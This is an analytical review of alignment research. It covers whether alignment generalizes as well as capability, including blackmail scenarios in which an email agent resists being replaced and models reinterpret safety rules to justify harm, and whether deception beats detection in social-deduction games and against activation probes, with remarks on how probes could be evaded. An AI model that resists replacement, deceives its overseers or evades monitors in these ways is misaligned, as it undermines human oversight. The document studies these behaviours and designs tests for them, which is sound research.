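In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied why examples of good behavior often fail to generalize. They hypothesize that the examples fit too many explanations. They demonstrated this with two copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, and a set of chats expressing cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie.

Each copy first trained on documents that explained the preferences. One copy's documents attributed them to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on the same chats. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transportation, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

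This supports one premise of the pessimists' argument about simplicity, that the same examples can lead to different aims. It also shows that developers can influence which aim a model learns by explaining the examples first.

The team then tried the method on scenarios in which a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing harm. The documents discussed a model spec, a statement of how the model should behave. The later training, called fine-tuning, used short conversations that followed the spec.

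| Model | Original misconduct | Fine-tuning with written reasoning | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to the combined result. This may help explain why OpenAI's team, which midtrained on documents about aligned AIs but left out safety training, found no significant difference on agentic tests. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the documents and stories in *Teaching Claude Why* reduced blackmail with only general chat training afterward.

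The shift was also narrower than it looks, because the spec gave specific guidance about self-preservation and protecting one's goals, which the scenarios test. Only the situation and format were new to the model. With enough fine-tuning on written reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached almost zero misconduct with or without the documents, so the test had become too easy to show a difference between the two methods.

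Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing a spec. With a spec that contained only rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify harm in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%. Like the ethical advice results, this suggests that alignment generalizes better when models learn reasons as well as behavior. But the figures cover only misconduct, so they don't show whether capabilities would have generalized even better.

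### Assessments from late 2026

Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, gives a less encouraging assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from May, since a company can find a few methods that carry over well even if most of what it tries does not. But Lindsey doesn't quantify "often" or "poorly", and compares alignment with what Anthropic wanted rather than with capability.

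Lindsey also mentions real incidents, including some in which AI systems attacked people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. In such cases, the systems' skills clearly carried over to new situations but their alignment did not. However, incidents are a biased sample for this comparison, because when an aligned model lacks the skill to finish an unfamiliar task, people call the failure a bug and nobody investigates the model's alignment.

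In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (August 2026), Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure, such as violating people's privacy. It worked on one kind at a time, and in all ten cases it improved the target benchmarks without degrading capabilities. This counts against the view that improving alignment always reduces capability. But the experiment changed the models' training rather than their situation, so it doesn't show whether alignment or capabilities hold up better when the situation changes. Improvement on a target benchmark may also fail to carry over, as it did in *Teaching Claude Why* after training close to the test.

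### A condition that could refute one reading

The evidence so far suggests only that alignment sometimes generalizes well and sometimes badly, and that the training method makes a large difference. To test whether skill generalizes further than alignment, researchers have to put both through the same shift after comparable training. The table shows one such test for the retention reading. Its numbers are illustrative, and a pessimist and an optimist could agree on different ones.

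| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Claim | In unfamiliar agentic work, models lose more alignment than capability, by at least 5 percentage points |
| Systems | Twenty copies of Qwen2.5-32B, each fine-tuned on its own random selection of 10,000 short chats that teach office skills and 10,000 that teach good conduct, without tools or midtraining |
| Shift | From a chat that contains all the relevant emails to a job in which the model finds and answers them with tools, in the same 1,000 scenarios |
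| Capability score | Share of scenarios in which the model completes the job correctly |
| Alignment score | Share of scenarios in which the model tries to do the job as asked and attempts no forbidden action |
| Scale | A percentage point of one score counts as much as a point of the other |
| Baseline | Each copy's own scores in the chat version, with both starting near 80% |
| Margin | 5 points |
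| Date | Plan published by March 31, 2027, and results by December 31, 2027 |
| Refuting result | The 95% confidence interval for the average gap lies entirely below +5 |

The gap is the loss of alignment minus the loss of capability. If its standard deviation across the twenty copies is 10 points, the interval extends about 4.7 points on either side of the average. An average gap of −3 then gives an interval from −7.7 to 1.7, which refutes the claim. An average of +12 gives 7.3 to 16.7, which supports it, and an average of +4 gives −0.7 to 8.7, which leaves it undecided.

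Some of the design choices rule out particular ways of explaining away the result. The alignment score counts attempts, so a model can't look aligned because it failed at the blackmail. A model that does nothing fails on both scores. The tempting information appears in an email that every job requires the model to read, so no copy can pass by overlooking it. The testers use spare copies beforehand to adjust the difficulty of the jobs and the strength of the temptations until both scores are near 80%. This prevents a ceiling from distorting the scores, though the two sides still have to agree to treat a point of skill as equal to a point of alignment. They should also agree that the test is void if neither score falls by at least 5 points, because the shift was then too mild.

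The pessimist would probably win this version. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, fine-tuning without the documents still left Qwen2.5-32B misbehaving in 48% of cases, even with written reasoning. The optimist would have a much better chance with a second set of twenty copies, trained on the documents first. Because the first set tests a claim about a plain recipe and the second tests a claim about a better one, both sides should say in advance which claim they are betting on.

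### The objection that this is the wrong test

A pessimist could reply that Soares was writing about the sharp left turn, not office jobs. Someone can also accept encouraging results without changing their mind about the future. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones.

The objection is reasonable, since a model that declines to blackmail a manager might still go wrong after mastering several new sciences. But as with any threshold, anyone who raises it has to state it beforehand and discount the results that favor them too, including the original blackmail findings. They should also say what test they would accept, which system would have to take it, and what that system would have to do.

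Pessimists also need to explain where their confidence comes from. If behavior in present systems doesn't count as evidence, the claim rests on general arguments about feedback, simplicity and planning, and those arguments imply predictions about present systems. Suppose a pessimist is 70% confident in the claim and gives one of these predictions a 75% chance of success. If its failure would lower their confidence to 50%, its success can raise it only to about 77%, because the average of the two possible results, weighted by their chances, has to equal the present 70%. By the same rule, if failure would leave their confidence at 70%, success must leave it there too.

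Optimists have the same obligations. Someone who thinks alignment needs only a pointer can blame any failure on a badly chosen pointer, just as a pessimist can dismiss any success as shallow. To rule out that excuse, the optimist has to specify the training data before the test and accept the result if the model still misbehaves.

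## Is deception easier than detection?

Language models have played tens of thousands of games in which some players lie and others try to catch them. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the results, partly because "easier" has at least four meanings.

| Reading | What would count against it | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A given model deceives better than it detects | It detects better than it deceives | A common scale for the two roles |
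| Deception gains more as models improve | From older to newer models, detection gains as much or more | The game and the models |
| Deceivers beat equally able detectors | Detectors win most games when one model plays both sides | The rules |
| Deceiving costs less | Detectors reach a stated success rate more cheaply | The resource and the success rate |

Game results are evidence about which side wins under stated rules and how the balance shifts as models improve. They can't settle whether a given model deceives better than it detects, because win rates don't separate the model's skill in a role from the advantage the rules give that role.

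### Ratings from wins and losses

The best-known evidence that deception gains more than detection comes from a text version of *Among Us* that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso built. Two impostors try to kill five crewmates unseen. When someone reports a body or calls a meeting, the survivors talk for three rounds and vote on whom to eject. The crew wins by ejecting both impostors or finishing its tasks, and the impostors win by outnumbering the crew or lasting 50 steps. The models playing the game received the rules but no examples of how to lie.

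In 2,054 games among 18 models available in April 2025, reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher deception ratings than the rest. Their detection ratings were about the same as those of smaller models and models without reasoning training. Deception ratings also rose with release date, while detection ratings showed no such trend.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso describe models trained by reinforcement learning as "comparatively much better at producing deception than detecting it". The comparison is with the average of the 18 models, so the result is evidence about which models gained more in which role. It doesn't show that any model is better at deceiving than at detecting deception.

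Even when a model gains equally at deception and detection, its ratings can show a larger gain at deception. Each of the seven seats in a game went to a randomly chosen model, so a model usually made up half of an impostor team but only a fifth of a crew. Suppose a team is as strong as the average of its members, and a new model is 100 Elo points better than average in both roles. It would raise an impostor team's strength by 50 points and a crew's by 20. Because each player's rating follows the team's results, the model's deception rating would settle about 50 points above average and its detection rating only about 20 above.

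This could explain part of the pattern, but probably not all of it. Diluted detection ratings should still rise a little with release date, unless random variation hides the trend. In a smaller experiment, two models played 400 games against each other. Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) won more often as an impostor, and Phi-4 (about 15 billion) won more often as a crewmate. That fits the pessimistic view, but the models come from different companies and differ in much more than size.

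A win also doesn't require a successful lie, since an impostor can hide until time runs out.

### Measuring what players believe

Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to measure deception more directly. The study covers 21 models and 8,718 games of *Among Us*, with four or five crewmates and one or two impostors. Just before and just after each discussion, every living player privately estimated how likely each other player was to be an impostor. An impostor's deceptive efficacy is

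ΔS = the average, over crewmates, of (suspicion before − suspicion after).

If crewmates thought an impostor 40% likely to be guilty before the discussion and 30% afterward, ΔS is +0.10, meaning the impostor has reduced their suspicion. The detection score is 1 minus the average squared error of a crewmate's estimates, so a perfect detector scores 1.

In 6,798 of the games, one model played all the crewmates and another played all the impostors, which avoids the problem of mixed teams. Mirakhor rated 20 models in each role by their share of wins and compared the ratings with the measures of belief. Crew ratings correlated strongly with detection (0.81), but impostor ratings correlated only weakly with deceptive efficacy (0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.42). Impostor ratings correlated more strongly with a score that combines killing and surviving (0.47). Two other rating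 systems gave similar results for deceptive efficacy.

So a rise in a "deception" rating based on wins may reflect better killing and hiding. But the correlation may also be low because ΔS misses much of what makes a good deceiver. An impostor that kills unseen and walks into the next room looking innocent has misled everyone before the meeting starts. ΔS doesn't count this, and if suspicion of the impostor is only 10% by then, talking can lower that suspicion by at most 10 percentage points.

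In the other 1,920 games, one model played every seat. For all 21 models, suspicion of the impostor rose on average during discussions, by 0.5 to 16.7 percentage points. Larger open models, whose weights anyone can download, were better at detection than small ones, but not at deception.

| Models | Detection score | Average rise in suspicion of the impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Open, 3–4 billion parameters | 0.797 | 5.0 points |
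| Open, 8 billion | 0.788 | 3.1 points |
| Open, 26–70 billion | 0.831 | 9.9 points |
| Closed, cheaper versions | 0.833 | 8.2 points |
| Closed, top versions | 0.839 | 9.6 points |

Mirakhor's summary is "Capacity buys detection, not deception." On its face, this is the opposite of what Golechha and Garriga-Alonso concluded.

### Problems with the belief measure

When one model plays every role, the liar and its audience improve together. An impostor played by a 70-billion-parameter model has to fool crewmates played by the same model, so its lies could be much better than a small model's and still work less well. The data fit this explanation. Across the 21 models, detection score and deceptive efficacy have a correlation of −0.75, so impostors tended to do worse against better detectors.

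Games between different models are better evidence here. Mirakhor reports that detection rose with model size in these games too, while deceptive efficacy did not. But the models played only 74 of the 380 possible combinations of crew and impostor, so they did not all face the same opponents.

Suspicion may also rise regardless of what the impostor says. In a discussion, crewmates share what they saw, and some of it will point to the impostor. If suspicion of a silent impostor would rise by 30 points, an impostor whose lies limit the rise to 10 points has deceived the crew quite well, even though its ΔS is −0.10. Mirakhor did not include silent impostors for comparison, and calculated the change in suspicion only for impostors. So although suspicion rose while impostors were talking, the results don't show that talking caused the rise.

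Evidence from similar games suggests that discussion raises suspicion of deceivers more than of honest players. In one set of *Werewolf* games, where a few secret werewolves hide among villagers, suspicion of the werewolves rose from about 52% to 62% over the game while suspicion of the villagers stayed near 45%. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) reports that deceptive players attracted more suspicion when they spoke late, but honest players did not. Either result could mean that the lies were clumsy, or that evidence against guilty players builds up however well they lie.

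The software also affected the results. It checked players' claims about where they had been against its records, and could insert "LIE DETECTED" into listeners' prompts. It also gave impostors ready-made alibis and a choice of three lies for each meeting. Mirakhor added these features because models kept inventing places they had never visited and confessing to murders. The features make the games more orderly, but they give detectors help that would be hard to get elsewhere. They also leave less room for a more capable model to lie better than a mediocre one.

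The detection scores also need a baseline. A crewmate in a game with three other crewmates and one impostor could ignore all evidence and always answer 25%. Its average squared error would be 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19, for a score of 0.81. Across the four team sizes, guessing this way scores about 0.80 on average. The open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer did no better. The best of the 21 models scored 0.857, less than a third of the way from this guess to a perfect score. On this evidence, even good models learned rather little about who was lying, although Mirakhor calls detection "solved".

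### How the rules decide who wins

Games in which one model plays every player cleanly test whether deceivers beat equally able detectors. In Mirakhor's data, whether the deceivers win depends on the size of the teams.

| Crewmates | Impostors | Games won by impostors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 6.5% |
| 5 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 5 | 2 | 34.8% |
| 4 | 2 | 54.4% |

When the same models played with four crewmates, a single impostor almost always lost, but two impostors won a small majority of games. Two impostors can vouch for each other, and they need only two kills to equal the crew's numbers, while one impostor needs three. The role also mattered more than the model when different models played each other. In 26 of 37 pairs, the crew won more often regardless of which model played it.

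People can therefore cite the last row of the table to claim that deceivers beat equally able detectors, or the other three rows to claim the opposite. Neither claim is true of *Among Us* in general, let alone of deception in general.

The same goes for the *Werewolf* games in which suspicion of villagers stayed steady. In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) ran 100 of these games, each with two werewolves, four villagers and two others who could protect or investigate players. Werewolves won 70, villagers won 10, and 20 ended without a winner. The split could be quite different with a third werewolf or a longer debate.

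Agarwal and colleagues also offer a hypothesis about gains, that "deception scales more quickly than detection". Their experiment can't test it because they don't name the model that played or compare models. They report that players were right 72% of the time when they judged a statement deceptive, but only 52% of the time overall. A model labeled a statement deceptive if its speaker privately said it was, and speakers said this of 69.4% of all statements. A listener who called every statement deceptive would therefore have been right 69.4% of the time, close to the players' 72% and well above their 52%.

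Those labels are doubtful. Villagers, who have little reason to lie, called 107 of their own 150 statements deceptive, often because they had hedged or left something out. The paper's totals also conflict. According to the abstract, werewolves deceived in 31% of their turns, but the table of statements lists 56 of their 74 statements (76%) as deceptive.

### Other games, other quantities

*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) lets players choose whether to deceive. At the start of each mission, five players secretly choose to be cooperators, who try to complete it, or defectors, who try to sabotage it without being accused. In over 1,000 games with 12 models, the models that were better at accusing defectors also tended to be better at sabotage. Olson and colleagues infer that the two abilities develop together.

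This counts against the idea that models get better at deceiving but not at detecting deception. It doesn't show which ability grew more. The average accusation score rose from roughly 1.1 to 1.7 on a scale the team devised, and the rate of successful sabotage rose from roughly 20% to 45%. These are different scales, so the comparison depends on how points on one are converted to points on the other.

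Letting the models choose their roles also makes their sabotage rates hard to compare. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most successful defector, but it chose to cooperate 95% of the time. Its sabotage rate comes from the few missions it betrayed, which may have been unusually promising. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose to defect 80% of the time, so its rate covers both good and bad opportunities.

In *Mini-Mafia*, a game with four players, detection isn't even the same kind of quantity as deception. At the start, a criminal kills one of two villagers and a detective learns who did it. The detective and the criminal then accuse each other, and the surviving villager has to decide whom to believe. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, model the criminal's chance p of winning as

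ln(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d),

where m is the criminal's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v is the villager's skill at detection. They fitted it to 14,000 games among ten models, and it predicted results they had held back fairly well.

The formula subtracts truth-telling (d) from deception (m), so those two share a scale. Detection (v) multiplies the difference and isn't on that scale, so asking whether m is larger than v is meaningless. If the criminal is more persuasive than the detective, m − d is positive, and a higher v helps the criminal, even though v is supposed to measure detection. The quantity Costa and Vicente call detection is therefore how strongly a villager responds to whichever speaker is more convincing.

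Their results also give little support to the idea that detection improves steadily with general ability. Grok 3 Mini, a small and cheap model, voted correctly 85.7% of the time as the villager. The frontier model Claude Sonnet 4 came last with 50.6%, about the same as a coin flip and behind two models with only 7 and 8 billion parameters.

Some models seem able to sustain a deception. In a *Werewolf* benchmark described by The Decoder, GPT-5's "manipulation rate" was 93% on both of the first two days, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 60% to 44%. This makes it harder to conclude from Mirakhor's result that language models can't deceive each other. Engels and colleagues studied four kinds of oversight game and found that which side gains more from general ability depends on the game.

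### Detectors that can see inside the model

In all these games, detectors judge what other players say and do. A company checking its own model can also look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, on activations recorded while Phi-4 processed honest and dishonest text from outside the game. Then they applied it to *Among Us*.

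Given a random deceptive action and a random honest one, the probe scored the deceptive one higher 99% of the time. For outright lies, the figure was 94%. In *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026), five AI judges tried to tell wolves from villagers by their words in a Chinese version of *Werewolf*, and were right 61–70% of the time. The two measures are different, but the gap suggests that access to a model's internals can matter a lot.

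The probe that detected the deception is a separate program reading Phi-4's activations, so the result doesn't show that Phi-4 detects better than it deceives. The earlier comparison was between two players with the same information, whereas the probe has access to part of the deceiver's internal state. Anyone who claims that deception is easier than detection has to say which comparison they mean. Developers can read their own models' activations, but the victim of a scam written by someone else's model can't.

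The probe may also have learned to recognize the impostor's role rather than deception. Impostors are told their role and take most of the deceptive actions, so a probe that recognized the role would score well without detecting lies. Cui and colleagues give a similar warning about their judges, because nobody had checked whether the statements in their games were true. *Telling FIBS* (2026) offers a way to separate role from deception. Its *Werewolf* data include 1,673 statements by players on the werewolves' side that contain no falsehood, and the same number by townspeople who were instructed to state one. A probe that recognizes only roles would misclassify both groups.

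A probe that scores well in a game can still raise many false alarms in settings where deception is rarer. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive statements and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If half of all statements are deceptive, 95% of its flags are correct. If one statement in a hundred is deceptive, only about 16% are. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also did not train Phi-4 to evade the probe. A hostile developer might do so deliberately, and ordinary training might do so by accident if developers penalized a model whenever the probe fired.

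Access also affects how much compute detection takes. A trained probe takes little compute to run, because it adds one small calculation to work the model is already doing. Detectors who see only words may need long reasoning to catch a lie that took a sentence to tell. None of these studies measured how much compute each side needs to achieve a given result. One could do so by letting the crew think for longer until it wins half its games, then comparing the two sides' compute. The ratio would depend on the rules, as win rates do, but if the crew needed four times the impostors' compute with one generation of models and eight times with the next, under the same rules, deception would have come to need less compute relative to detection.

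### A condition for the claim about gains

A fair test of whether deception improves more than detection as models get better needs single-model teams, fixed rules, and an outcome that depends on conversation. The version below uses only the meetings from *Among Us*. Scripted software plays the earlier part of each game, so every model starts from the same situations.

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
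| Claim | From an older model to a better one, deception gains more than detection, by at least 50 Elo points on average |
| Systems | One older and one newer model from each of twelve developers, released at least a year apart, with the newer one higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index |
| Task | One model plays an impostor and another plays four crewmates, each of whom saw part of what happened; they talk for three rounds and vote |
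| Who wins | The crew if it ejects the impostor, otherwise the impostor |
| Access | Crewmates see only public statements and what they witnessed, with no lie detector and no ready-made alibis |
| Scale | Elo points, calculated from the impostor's odds of winning |
| Baseline | The older model playing against itself |
| Margin | 50 points, enough to raise an impostor's chance of winning from 50% to 57% |
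| Games | 1,000 for each of the four combinations of older and newer model |
| Date | Plan published by March 31, 2027, and results by December 31, 2027 |
| Refuting result | The 95% confidence interval for the average difference in gains lies entirely below +50 |

The difference in gains turns out to be simple to calculate. Let W(a, b) be the impostor's odds of winning, converted to Elo points, when model a is the impostor and model b is the crew. Let O be the older model and N the newer one. The gain in deception is how much W rises when N replaces O as the impostor, averaged over both crews:

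½ [W(N, O) − W(O, O) + W(N, N) − W(O, N)].

The gain in detection is how much W falls when N replaces O as the crew, averaged over both impostors:

½ [W(O, O) − W(O, N) + W(N, O) − W(N, N)].

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves

W(N, N) − W(O, O).

The test compares how well impostors do when the newer model plays itself and when the older model plays itself, which cancels any fixed advantage the rules give impostors. Matches between the two models are still necessary to show whether a gain for impostors came from better deception or worse detection.

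If the difference has a standard deviation of 60 points across the twelve developers, the confidence interval extends about 38 points on either side of the average. An average of −5 gives an interval from −43 to 33, which refutes the claim. An average of 100 gives 62 to 138, which supports it, and an average of 40 gives 2 to 78, which leaves it undecided.

Both sides should agree on two further safeguards. The testers should use spare models beforehand to choose situations in which impostors win about half the time, because a game that one side nearly always wins can't show much improvement. They should also count how often each model refuses to lie or confesses. A newer model with better honesty training might do so more often, which would make it look worse at deceiving when it was only less willing. A pair shouldn't count if either model does this in more than 2% of its games as an impostor.

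Mirakhor's games allow a rough calculation of the same kind. When one model played every seat, impostors won 36% of games with the open models of 3–4 billion parameters and 17% with those of 26–70 billion. This is a fall of about 180 Elo points, so the crew's skills gained far more than the impostors'. Between the cheaper and the top closed models, the impostors' win rate barely changed, from 22.9% to 23.3%. Neither comparison supports the claim that deception gains more. But these games mix lying with killing and chores, some listeners received lie warnings, and a larger model is not the same as a later one. The proposed test would slightly favor an optimist, though Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's trend with release date is a reason not to be too confident.

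### From games to real deception

Even a clear result would apply mainly to games played with words. The loser of the bet could fairly argue that real deception by an AI might involve flawed code or a misleading research report, and that the balance could be different there, since results vary so much between games. But the winner could raise the same objection to any wider claim the loser still held. To test a wider claim, researchers could keep the four combinations of older and newer models and replace the meeting with a code review, in which one model hides a flaw and the other looks for it.

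Games also measure how well a model can deceive when told to, which is different from whether it would choose to. Olson and colleagues worried that models treat lying in a game as harmless play, so they set the same rules in ten stories, from a fantasy quest to a hospital. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the deceptive role in 24% of missions in the fantasy story and in none in the hospital. GPT-4o's rate fell from 29% to 3%. A model's record in *Among Us* is therefore a poor guide to how often it would lie to a doctor, although it may indicate how well it could lie.

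The number of attempts matters too. The critic quoted at the start of the debate about AI oversight was talking about a hostile system that looks for the cases where people are weak, not about average games. Suppose a detector catches 95% of lies and a model can make 50 independent attempts. If nothing happens when the model is caught, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 92%. If the company shuts it down the first time it is caught, that chance is 5%. A game can measure the detection rate, but the model's chance of success also depends on what the company does after it catches a lie.
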